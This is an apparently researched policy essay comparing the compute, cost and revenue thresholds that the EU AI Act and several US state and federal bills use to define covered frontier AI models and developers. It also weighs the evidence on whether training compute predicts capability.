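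The two claims are hard to reconcile, since nobody can set a threshold at the current frontier without some idea of how much compute GPT-4 used. The officials probably relied on published estimates and did not want to use them to classify named companies, particularly when the law leaves companies to count their own operations. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said the threshold was meant to capture "the most advanced models".

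### California's $100 million test

SB 1047 covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not avoid coverage through a cheap private contract.

At the example's chip speed and utilisation, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so reaching 10^26 takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $139 million, which is enough for the bill to cover the model. If chips delivered twice as many operations per dollar, the same 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover the same model because it would fall below the cost threshold.

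The point at which this happens is a price of $1.44 per chip-hour at the original speed. Below it, the cost test decides how large a model must be to fall under the law:

| Operations per dollar, relative to the example | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest model covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $139 million | 10^26 |
| 2× | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 4× | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

This drift had arguably begun before the legislature voted. Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, did the same calculation that March in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and got $69 million for 10^26 operations. He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and abandoned attempts, which raised the figure to $104 million. On his assumptions, whether the bill covered a model just over 10^26 could depend on whether failed attempts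 counted towards the cost, and the bill's wording left room to argue about that.

The cost test gave smaller companies a simple guarantee that they could ignore the bill if they had spent less than $100 million on computation. It worked less well as a measure of danger, because cheaper chips don't make a model with a given ability to help an attacker any safer, and they allow more people to build one. The bill's first version, from February 2024, had no cost test. It also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so it would have reached smaller models as training methods improved. Legislators dropped that alternative and added the $100 million floor.

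New York's legislature combined the same two tests, compute and training cost, in the RAISE Act it first passed in June 2025. California left training cost out of SB 53, and New York dropped it from the final RAISE Act. Both laws instead apply a revenue test to the company, and revenue does not fall when chips get cheaper.

### A line above existing models or one that catches them

One argument for the American threshold was that it would affect few companies. Clark thought that by early 2024 very few had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many, probably including the French developer Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that Europe's threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected. Officials must be able to interpret the test results from every company above a threshold, so a threshold that covers few companies also suits a government with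 few officials who can do this.

The Commission wrote in 2024 that a handful of companies were building models with systemic risk and that training a model to 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros. Clark estimated that the same amount of training would cost $7 million, or $10 million with failures. He assumed the newest chips at a bulk discount, while the Commission relied on Epoch AI's estimates, which drew on models that companies had already trained, mostly on older hardware. Clark's method was better for predicting how many companies would cross the threshold in later years, because later developers would use the newer chips. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

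A threshold above the frontier also gives companies and agencies time to prepare, since no company is in breach when the law takes effect and agencies can hire staff before the first report arrives. Such a threshold fits the view of Anderljung and colleagues that large-scale danger might begin with the next generation of models. If that view is right, a threshold at 10^25 leads regulators to spend effort on models whose dangers people have largely had a chance to see.

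The argument for covering existing models starts from doubt about that view. If nobody can reliably test for dangerous abilities, we can't be sure that GPT-4 and Gemini lack them, and officials learn more from examining real models than from waiting for larger ones. A low threshold also need not be expensive. Hacker cited an estimate from The Future Society, a non-profit that supported the rules, that compliance would add roughly 1% to development costs even for models trained with around 10^24 operations. The group had an interest in a low figure, but even a cost several times higher would be small compared with the cost of training.

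The legal effect of crossing the threshold also matters. In Europe, crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses none. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to make that argument to the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. American drafters made the threshold part of the definition of a covered model and gave developers no comparable way to contest it, so setting it too low would have been a more serious mistake.

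The difference between the two choices mattered less by the time the laws took effect. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. At that rate, leading models would reach a threshold of five times GPT-4's compute in about a year, and a threshold set at the frontier in December 2023 would be about a tenth of the frontier by August 2025, when the European duties began to apply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with the American threshold from 2023, which several models had already passed.

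## Which models and companies fall inside the law

Drafters have used four kinds of test to decide which models and companies a law covers. An absolute compute test covers every model trained with more than a fixed number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. A relative test covers models about as capable as the best on the market, so the group changes as the market does. A cost test covers models that cost more than a stated sum to train, and a size test depends on the developer's revenue or spending. Most of the texts combine two of these tests.

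| Text | Test on the model | Test on the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; or designation by the Commission | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; or a fine-tune of such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | None |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue in the previous year |
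| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | All duties: over $100 million spent in total on computation for frontier models |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Any duties above $50 million revenue in the previous year; heavier duties above $500 million |
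| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, "large" above $50 million revenue with at least $1 billion of AI spending; "very large" above $5 billion with at least $10 billion |

Only Europe uses relative capability. The European Commission defines the class as the most advanced models "at that point in time", or those with an equivalent impact, and expects the models in it to change. To designate a model below 10^25 operations, the Commission uses criteria from an annex, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the kinds of input and output. Another criterion is the test of 10,000 business users, which negotiators took out of the article itself in December 2023. Because the definition is relative, it always covers some models, even if the best models of the day are harmless. With an absolute test, the number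 of models covered rises every year as training runs grow.

### Revenue and spending

The three state laws word their compute and revenue tests almost identically. The $500 million revenue figure they share began as a compromise in California. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by raising the figure from $100 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

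The states count a company's revenue from all sources. A carmaker that sells $100 billion of cars and trains one model using just over 10^26 operations is therefore a large frontier developer in California. It would not be one under the FRONTIER Act unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI.

The federal bill's revenue line is lower than it looks, because $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year. Its spending line does most of the work. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model, and their figures stay the same for three years:

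| | Revenue per year | AI spending per year | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | $600 million | $200 million | Large | Lowest tier |
| Company B | $100 million | $500 million | Lowest tier | Large |

In both systems a developer's figures include those of its affiliates, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. The federal definition of an affiliate may leave a gap, however. California's definition covers control exercised "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", while the FRONTIER Act's covers only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the federal definition excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. This is presumably a drafting error, since nobody would have a reason to exempt the simplest form of ownership.

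### A small model distilled from a large one

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often on text the larger one produced. A laboratory might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then distil it into a smaller one using 8 × 10^24. Training the small model would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour and the chip speeds assumed earlier. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois Act and both federal texts would cover the large model but not the small one, even if their abilities were close.

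New York's legislators had anticipated this. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that the version they first passed also treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computation cost more than $5 million. They defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The laboratory's small model would have met that definition.

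The clause would have done little about imitators, though, because only "large developers" had duties, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A rival that bought access to the large model and trained the same $11 million imitation would have produced a frontier model, but it would have had no duties until it had trained about ten of them. The clause would therefore mainly have affected a leading company that released a distilled version of its own model to escape the rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 amendment, has no distillation clause.

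European law can cover the small model in two ways. The AI Act's recitals count computation used to generate synthetic training data, so if the large model used 3 × 10^24 operations to write the small one's training text, the small model's total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The Commission can also designate a model of any size based on its capabilities. The American texts do not mention the generation of training data.

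### Someone else's fine-tune

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model on any ordinary reading. But SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the start-up has used less than a hundredth of that. New York's definition has the same wording. This matters because the start-up might have removed the model's safeguards, which takes very little computation.

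Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition also leaves out businesses that only host or license other developers' models. A company that buys a model outright, for example from a bankrupt laboratory, may not be a frontier developer either, because it has not "trained, or initiated the training of" the model. The first version of New York's law treated a buyer of the full rights as the large developer. The amended Act requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes, but the Act's definition of a developer still depends on training.

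A harder case divides the computation between two companies:

- Company A trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations.
- Company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25.
- The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself.

In California and New York, the better reading is that a frontier model now exists but has no frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly text covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the FRONTIER Act is worded similarly. Because those specifications include the original training run, a regulator could argue that Company B qualifies, though a court might well disagree. An earlier Illinois amendment had a clause on people who make a "modified or derivative version" of a frontier model, but the version the Senate passed left it out.

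SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuned models more fully. A fine-tuned model became a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise it counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care to keep both its own model and the derivatives from causing critical harm. This was hard on open-weight developers, who cannot control what others do with published weights.

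The Commission chose a proportional test in its July 2025 guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The start-up in the first example would need 5 × 10^25 operations to become a provider, fifty times what it used. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that this test never applies to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

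A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the model's original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to modify a model whose original training took well over 3 × 10^25. If it knows the original total, it falls below the threshold and has no duties as a provider. If it can neither find nor estimate the total, it becomes a provider and must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This gives modifiers a reason to choose models whose developers publish their training compute.

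### Reinforcement learning and later updates

A model whose first training stage used 4 × 10^25 operations and whose reinforcement learning used 8 × 10^25 would pass Europe's threshold on the first stage alone. It would pass the thresholds in the United States only because SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, the Illinois Act and both federal texts count reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning generates attempts rather than adjusting parameters, but the texts refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both.

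The first version of the RAISE Act was less clear. Its operation count had no clause on later training, and its cost test covered only the "final training run". At the same prices, the first stage cost about $56 million and the reinforcement learning about $111 million. The model would have exceeded the $100 million threshold if a court counted reinforcement learning as all or part of the final run, but not if it counted only the first stage.

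Under the newer texts, a model can also become a frontier model after release. If a developer launches a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the updated model is a frontier model even though the original was not. Each update's computation adds to the total, so a developer cannot keep a model below the threshold indefinitely by making small updates.

### A model that never leaves the company

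SB 53 applies to a laboratory even if it spends months using its best model to write code and run experiments before selling anything. However, the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the report required for a release. Large developers must cover internal use in their safety plans and send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks of that use, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers have neither duty. For a purely internal model, they must report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they have few other obligations.

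The first RAISE Act went further by defining deployment to include the developer's own use, except for "training or developing the frontier model" and evaluating frontier models. A laboratory that used one model to help build the next would arguably have fallen outside both exemptions and needed its safety plan in place before that use. The 2026 amendment adopted California's approach.

The FRONTIER Act covers models "made available or used" in commerce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from internal use, and that the Commerce Secretary could suspend internal use of any developer's frontier model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Europe's rules apply most weakly to internal use. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and its recitals exclude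 purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Even the most capable model in the world might therefore fall outside these rules while its developer kept it in the laboratory.

### A rich laboratory with few customers

Investors have given some laboratories billions of dollars before they had much to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Suppose such a laboratory spends $1.5 billion on AI over three years, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $278 million, releases it to a few customers and earns $10 million a year.

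| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Act | Full systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047 | Full duties |
| RAISE Act as passed | Full duties |
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Lighter duties only |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier only |
| Great American AI Act draft | None |

The laboratory falls outside the June draft because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, the drafters set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets it at $50 million. The July bill removed that threshold from the lowest tier and added a test of AI spending, but a developer must also pass a revenue test to count as "large", so the laboratory does not qualify despite spending $1.5 billion. If the spending test is meant to identify companies able to build dangerous models,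 the revenue test works against that purpose.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent part of 2025 as a White House adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argued that legislators should start with companies rather than models. Legislators would identify the few large companies working at the frontier, for instance by their spending on AI research, and regulate their conduct as a whole. A compute threshold ties the law to one way of making one model, and developers keep changing their methods. The risks also come from activities that no single model defines, such as how a company guards its weights and research secrets or uses unreleased systems. Banking law is a rough parallel, since American regulators supervise bank holding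 companies more strictly above certain amounts of total assets, regardless of their individual loans.

The proposal resolves several of the hard cases. The distilled model, the model trained mostly by reinforcement learning and the internal model all belong to a company that is already covered, so nobody has to decide whether each one passes a threshold.

It does much less about companies outside the group. Newsom's expert panel, which reported in the same month, advised against generic thresholds based on the developer's size, partly because a small company can have a large effect. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding research, earlier experiments and chip purchases. A spending test might miss a company like that, and every compute threshold in the table would have missed V3, which used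 roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Of the tests in use, only Europe's power to designate a model for its capabilities could cover it.

A bigger weakness of spending thresholds is that they take effect late. A company knows its planned training compute when a run starts, but its spending becomes official only when its accounts are finalised. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would require a safety framework from any developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months. A company newly above the threshold would have 120 days to publish the framework, counted from when the spending was first recognised in its audited accounts, and could train and release a model in the meantime. The draft also counts only work aimed at general abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition", which leaves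 room to argue about a company's aims.

Ball's draft had no compute threshold or revenue test, so a rich laboratory with few customers would have to produce a safety framework. The framework had to list the models and training runs it covered and justify any exclusions. The company, rather than the statute, would decide which models matter, though the public could at least read its decision. Anyone who fine-tuned a model counted as its developer, but a small start-up would spend far too little to need a framework.

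A developer also had to publish a specification of how its models should behave if it averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States over twelve months and minors might foreseeably use its products. Any developer of a language model designed mainly for children had to do the same, regardless of its number of users. The draft counted only people who had signed in or made a call through the company's programming interface, so it could undercount the users of a chatbot that didn't require an account. User numbers suit this duty because it concerns how chatbots treat the public, but they are a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since an unreleased model could pose that risk without having any public users.

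The FRONTIER Act uses the same $1 billion and 36-month figures as Ball's draft, which suggests, but does not prove, that its drafters borrowed them. But its spending test applies only to companies with a model above the compute threshold, as the states' revenue tests do. A company could spend $10 billion on AI, keep every model at 9 × 10^25 operations, and have no obligations under any of the American texts in the table.

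## How well training compute has predicted capability

Exempting a company whose models all fall just below a compute threshold makes sense only if those models are less dangerous than models trained with slightly more compute. The thresholds are therefore justified only if more training compute brings more dangerous abilities, consistently enough that few models are misclassified.

Heim and Koessler (2024), writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung's institute, defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Sara Hooker (2024) called them shortsighted in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that sells language models. Heim and Koessler answered her in a revision of their paper.

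### The debate of 2024

Heim and Koessler described three linked correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%.

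Nobody can tell from an 11% lower loss whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and Hooker focused on this gap between loss and practical ability. She wrote that scaling laws have held only for loss, that many practical abilities improve irregularly, and that researchers often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. She made an exception for code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. This exception matters because writing code is closely related to hacking. Heim and Koessler conceded most of her other points, calling compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the three correlations is perfect and risk also depends on who the attackers are and how well society can defend itself.

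Hooker also argued that small models were overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. But parameters are only one factor in training compute, and the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives a smaller gap:

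| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM 176B (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The newer Llama 3 8B beat Falcon with about a fifth of the compute. BLOOM, another large model that Hooker showed losing to a small one, used less compute than Llama 3 8B. All three models were far below 10^25 operations, so none of these comparisons involves a model that a legal threshold misclassified.

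The two sides agreed that operations are easy to compare across chips. Heim and Koessler added that a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model or its data. Hooker replied that the texts left the count vague and did not explain, for example, what to do with a system that chains several models together. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method hardly mattered while the compute of leading models quadrupled every year. That is fair for most models, but it does not help a developer whose total is close to the threshold.

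Heim and Koessler disagreed with Hooker most about what happens after the main training run. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer cannot evade a threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods the model would be worse. Hooker pointed to methods that raise ability with little or no extra training, such as step-by-step reasoning, access to search tools and picking the best of several answers. Both sides cited the same 2023 study. Heim and Koessler reported that it found such methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Hooker described the 5 to 20 times as a gain in performance, which would be a different and probably much larger claim.

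Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements. They predicted that these improvements would not let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also advised regulators to count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute.

Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of ability should then determine which precautions a developer must take. Hooker wanted to replace the fixed number with an index of several measures and to examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models. Her index would probably track danger better, but like Google's performance tests, it needs a finished model. Heim and Koessler rejected "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods,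 because there is no agreed way to measure the gain and publishing it could reveal a company's research secrets.

### Forecasts and counts of covered models

A first filter has to leave most models out. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They worked in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total AI compute. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1.
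2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and that models within a factor of ten of it take about 90%, as in 2017 to 2023.
4. They drew models at random in each size band until the band's compute ran out, and ran the whole procedure 1,000 times.

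Suppose released models use 10^27 operations in a year and the largest takes 20%, or 2 × 10^26. Models between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 then share 9 × 10^26 operations. If they average 8 × 10^25 each, there are about 11 of them.

| Median forecast (90% range) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
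| That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The bottom row barely changes, and Kumar and Manning suggested that regulators might value a threshold that gives them such a steady workload. But the steadiness follows largely from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. If the largest model always takes a similar share of total compute, then doubling the total also doubles the size of each model near the top, and the number of models stays the same.

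Every actual count from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90% range. This is weaker evidence than claimed, because the method was fitted to data from the same years. The forecast for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and 24 were observed, although the size of that year's largest model was fixed in advance.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached similar numbers. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts drew on Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent. Both could also miss models that the law covers, because the database leaves out many less prominent models and Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately.

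By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It rated its compute estimates as high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten, and it could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had reached the same threshold. The total fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, but many of the estimates are unsuitable for testing whether compute predicts ability. When a developer published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from the model's test scores, which assumes that compute and ability are linked.

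Epoch AI tested how accurately benchmark scores can be used to estimate training compute, using models whose compute was known. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. The middle-sized Llama 3 model had used 6.3 × 10^24, and its estimate was 2 × 10^25. Both models were below Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations but performed like models above it. Among models built with methods of about the same date, a tenfold difference in compute therefore predicts which model is more capable fairly well, but a twofold difference does not.

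### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 followed in August and did better on many tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before.

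The explanation is reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on the main training run as on everything after it. They then found ways to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimated that these methods cut the main-run compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on later training could match the result with a $20 million main run and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch AI called this estimate rough because it came from limited data and varied with the test.

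The training compute of the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have multiplied it by 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But according to Epoch AI, most of the best models of that period, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's estimated compute is about 6 × 10^25 operations, which would put most of the leading models released up to September 2025 below the American threshold.

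This undercuts one defence of the thresholds. When GPT-4 was still current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so the dangers would probably appear there first. By 2025 the best models were no longer consistently those trained with the most compute. OpenAI's risk ratings also did not follow training compute. It rated GPT-4.5 "Medium" overall, but as a precaution treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry. It revised its scale between the two releases, so the ratings are not strictly comparable.

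The scaling law still held. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how test scores rise with compute when methods hardly change, using eight Llama 3 models that were released within eight months and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as that trend implied, or better, but developers had found ways to improve a model with less compute.

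Heim and Koessler's prediction is still literally correct, since a tenfold gain is only about half of one GPT generation. The gain would also have fallen within the tenfold margin they proposed. But they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and a tenfold change within about a year is not very gradual. Their advice to ignore later training has held up less well. Epoch AI reported one estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, though it thought that pace could not last much more than a year. The American statutes avoid this mistake because they count reinforcement learning.

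Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would eventually apply the new methods to larger models. If so, the thresholds missed leading models only temporarily, while legislators were writing SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### Algorithmic progress

Reasoning training is an unusually large example of algorithmic progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to rules that rely on compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months) between 2012 and 2023.

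That range makes a large difference over the life of a statute. Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, and SB 53 began to apply it 27 months later:

| Halving time | Reduction over 27 months | Compute needed in January 2026 to match a 10^26 model of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 42 times | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 10 times | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | 3.8 times | 2.6 × 10^25 |

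On the central estimate, a developer in January 2026 needed only about as much compute as Europe's threshold to match the model that Biden's drafters had in mind. On the fast estimate it needed a quarter of that, and on the slow estimate it needed more than Europe's threshold. The calculation extends a trend past the years that Ho and colleagues measured, and they measured how well models predicted text, which is a very indirect measure of how dangerous they are. It also leaves out most of the gain from reasoning training.

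Algorithmic progress lets more developers reach a given ability, and with less compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trailed the frontier by a relatively small margin, and that new abilities would probably be widely available within a year. A law that covers only the first model to reach a dangerous ability therefore gives regulators perhaps a year's notice before others reach it with less compute. That notice may be useful if someone acts on it.

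Progress does not require lowering the threshold, though. Heim and Koessler pointed out that the same level of ability may become less dangerous as defences improve, and that officials may learn that covered models pose little risk. Lowering the threshold in step with progress would also cover many smaller companies and universities.

### Capability bought at the time of use

Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that reasons through 100,000 tokens before answering uses far more computation than one that answers immediately. Within limits, longer reasoning gives better answers, an effect called inference scaling.

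A user can also raise the chance of success by making many attempts, which doesn't change the model's training compute. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 1% chance becomes 95% after 300 attempts. For a model with 10^11 parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per attempt, the 300 attempts take 2 × 10^11 × 10^5 × 300 = 6 × 10^18 operations. One chip at the speed assumed in the earlier examples does this in about four hours for about $8.

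Real attempts at a task are not fully independent, and the user has to recognise a success. A hacker can check by running the code, while someone growing a virus would have to return to the laboratory to test each attempt. Repeated attempts therefore weaken a training-compute threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect on regulation depends on where developers use the computation. If they use it mainly to serve customers, it would undermine regulation based on training thresholds, because a model's ability would depend on how long someone runs it. If they use it in the laboratory to train better models, the effects are harder to predict. A developer might let a model reason at great length, train a successor to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process.

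The laws count much of the computation that goes into training, but none of them counts the computation customers use after release. Developers of covered models can account for that later use by testing the models with long reasoning and many attempts, as Heim and Koessler recommended in general terms. The laws don't require developers to test models below the threshold.

More recent work accepts Ord's concern but keeps the threshold. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds remain useful as a pre-screen, as Heim and Koessler argued, but cannot work alone. It calls for separate rules on inference and grades possible mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how ready the technology is. It also criticizes engineers and policy writers for mostly working on this separately. A simple inference threshold would be hard to write because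 the $8 attack above looks much like an afternoon of ordinary programming.

### Harmless models above the line, dangerous models below it

A compute threshold can cover a model that poses little danger or miss a dangerous one. Newsom raised both problems when he vetoed SB 1047, but the evidence for each is different.

Harmless models above Europe's threshold are fairly well documented. Epoch AI's 33 models include Inflection-2, a model from the oil company Aramco, and the video generators Sora and Veo 2, though Kumar and Manning doubted whether the AI Act covers video generators. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, has been available for anyone to download since July 2024, and nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to it. This doesn't prove the models are safe, since testers can rarely show that a dangerous ability is absent. Hooker added that models serving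 many languages need more compute to reach the same quality in each, so a single threshold also burdens developers for serving more people.

GPT-4.5 is the best candidate for a model above the American threshold, but its training compute is disputed. Epoch AI's June 2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, while tmychow assumed it was ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^26. Only the second figure would put the model inside the American definition.

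The evidence on models below the thresholds concerns ability more than danger. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, which was below both thresholds, and reported in January 2025 that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained o1 with more than 10^25 operations. R1 was therefore a leading model below both thresholds, but these results do not show that it could help anyone cause mass casualties.

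The closest cases to a dangerous model are Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, which their developers treated as possibly dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Epoch AI's speculative range for its training compute is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it could be on either side of the American line, as could GPT-5. Both were probably above Europe's line of 10^25. Serious harm from a general-purpose model trained with less compute than that therefore remains a prediction. Specialised biological tools are a known gap, because Heim and Koessler estimated that they need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the only threshold written for them lapsed with Biden's order.

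A compute threshold that covers a harmless model gives its developer some paperwork, but one that misses a dangerous model leaves the developer with no duties unless the Commission designates the model. The second mistake is worse, which favours a low threshold, even though most of the documented mistakes so far are harmless models that Europe's low threshold covered.

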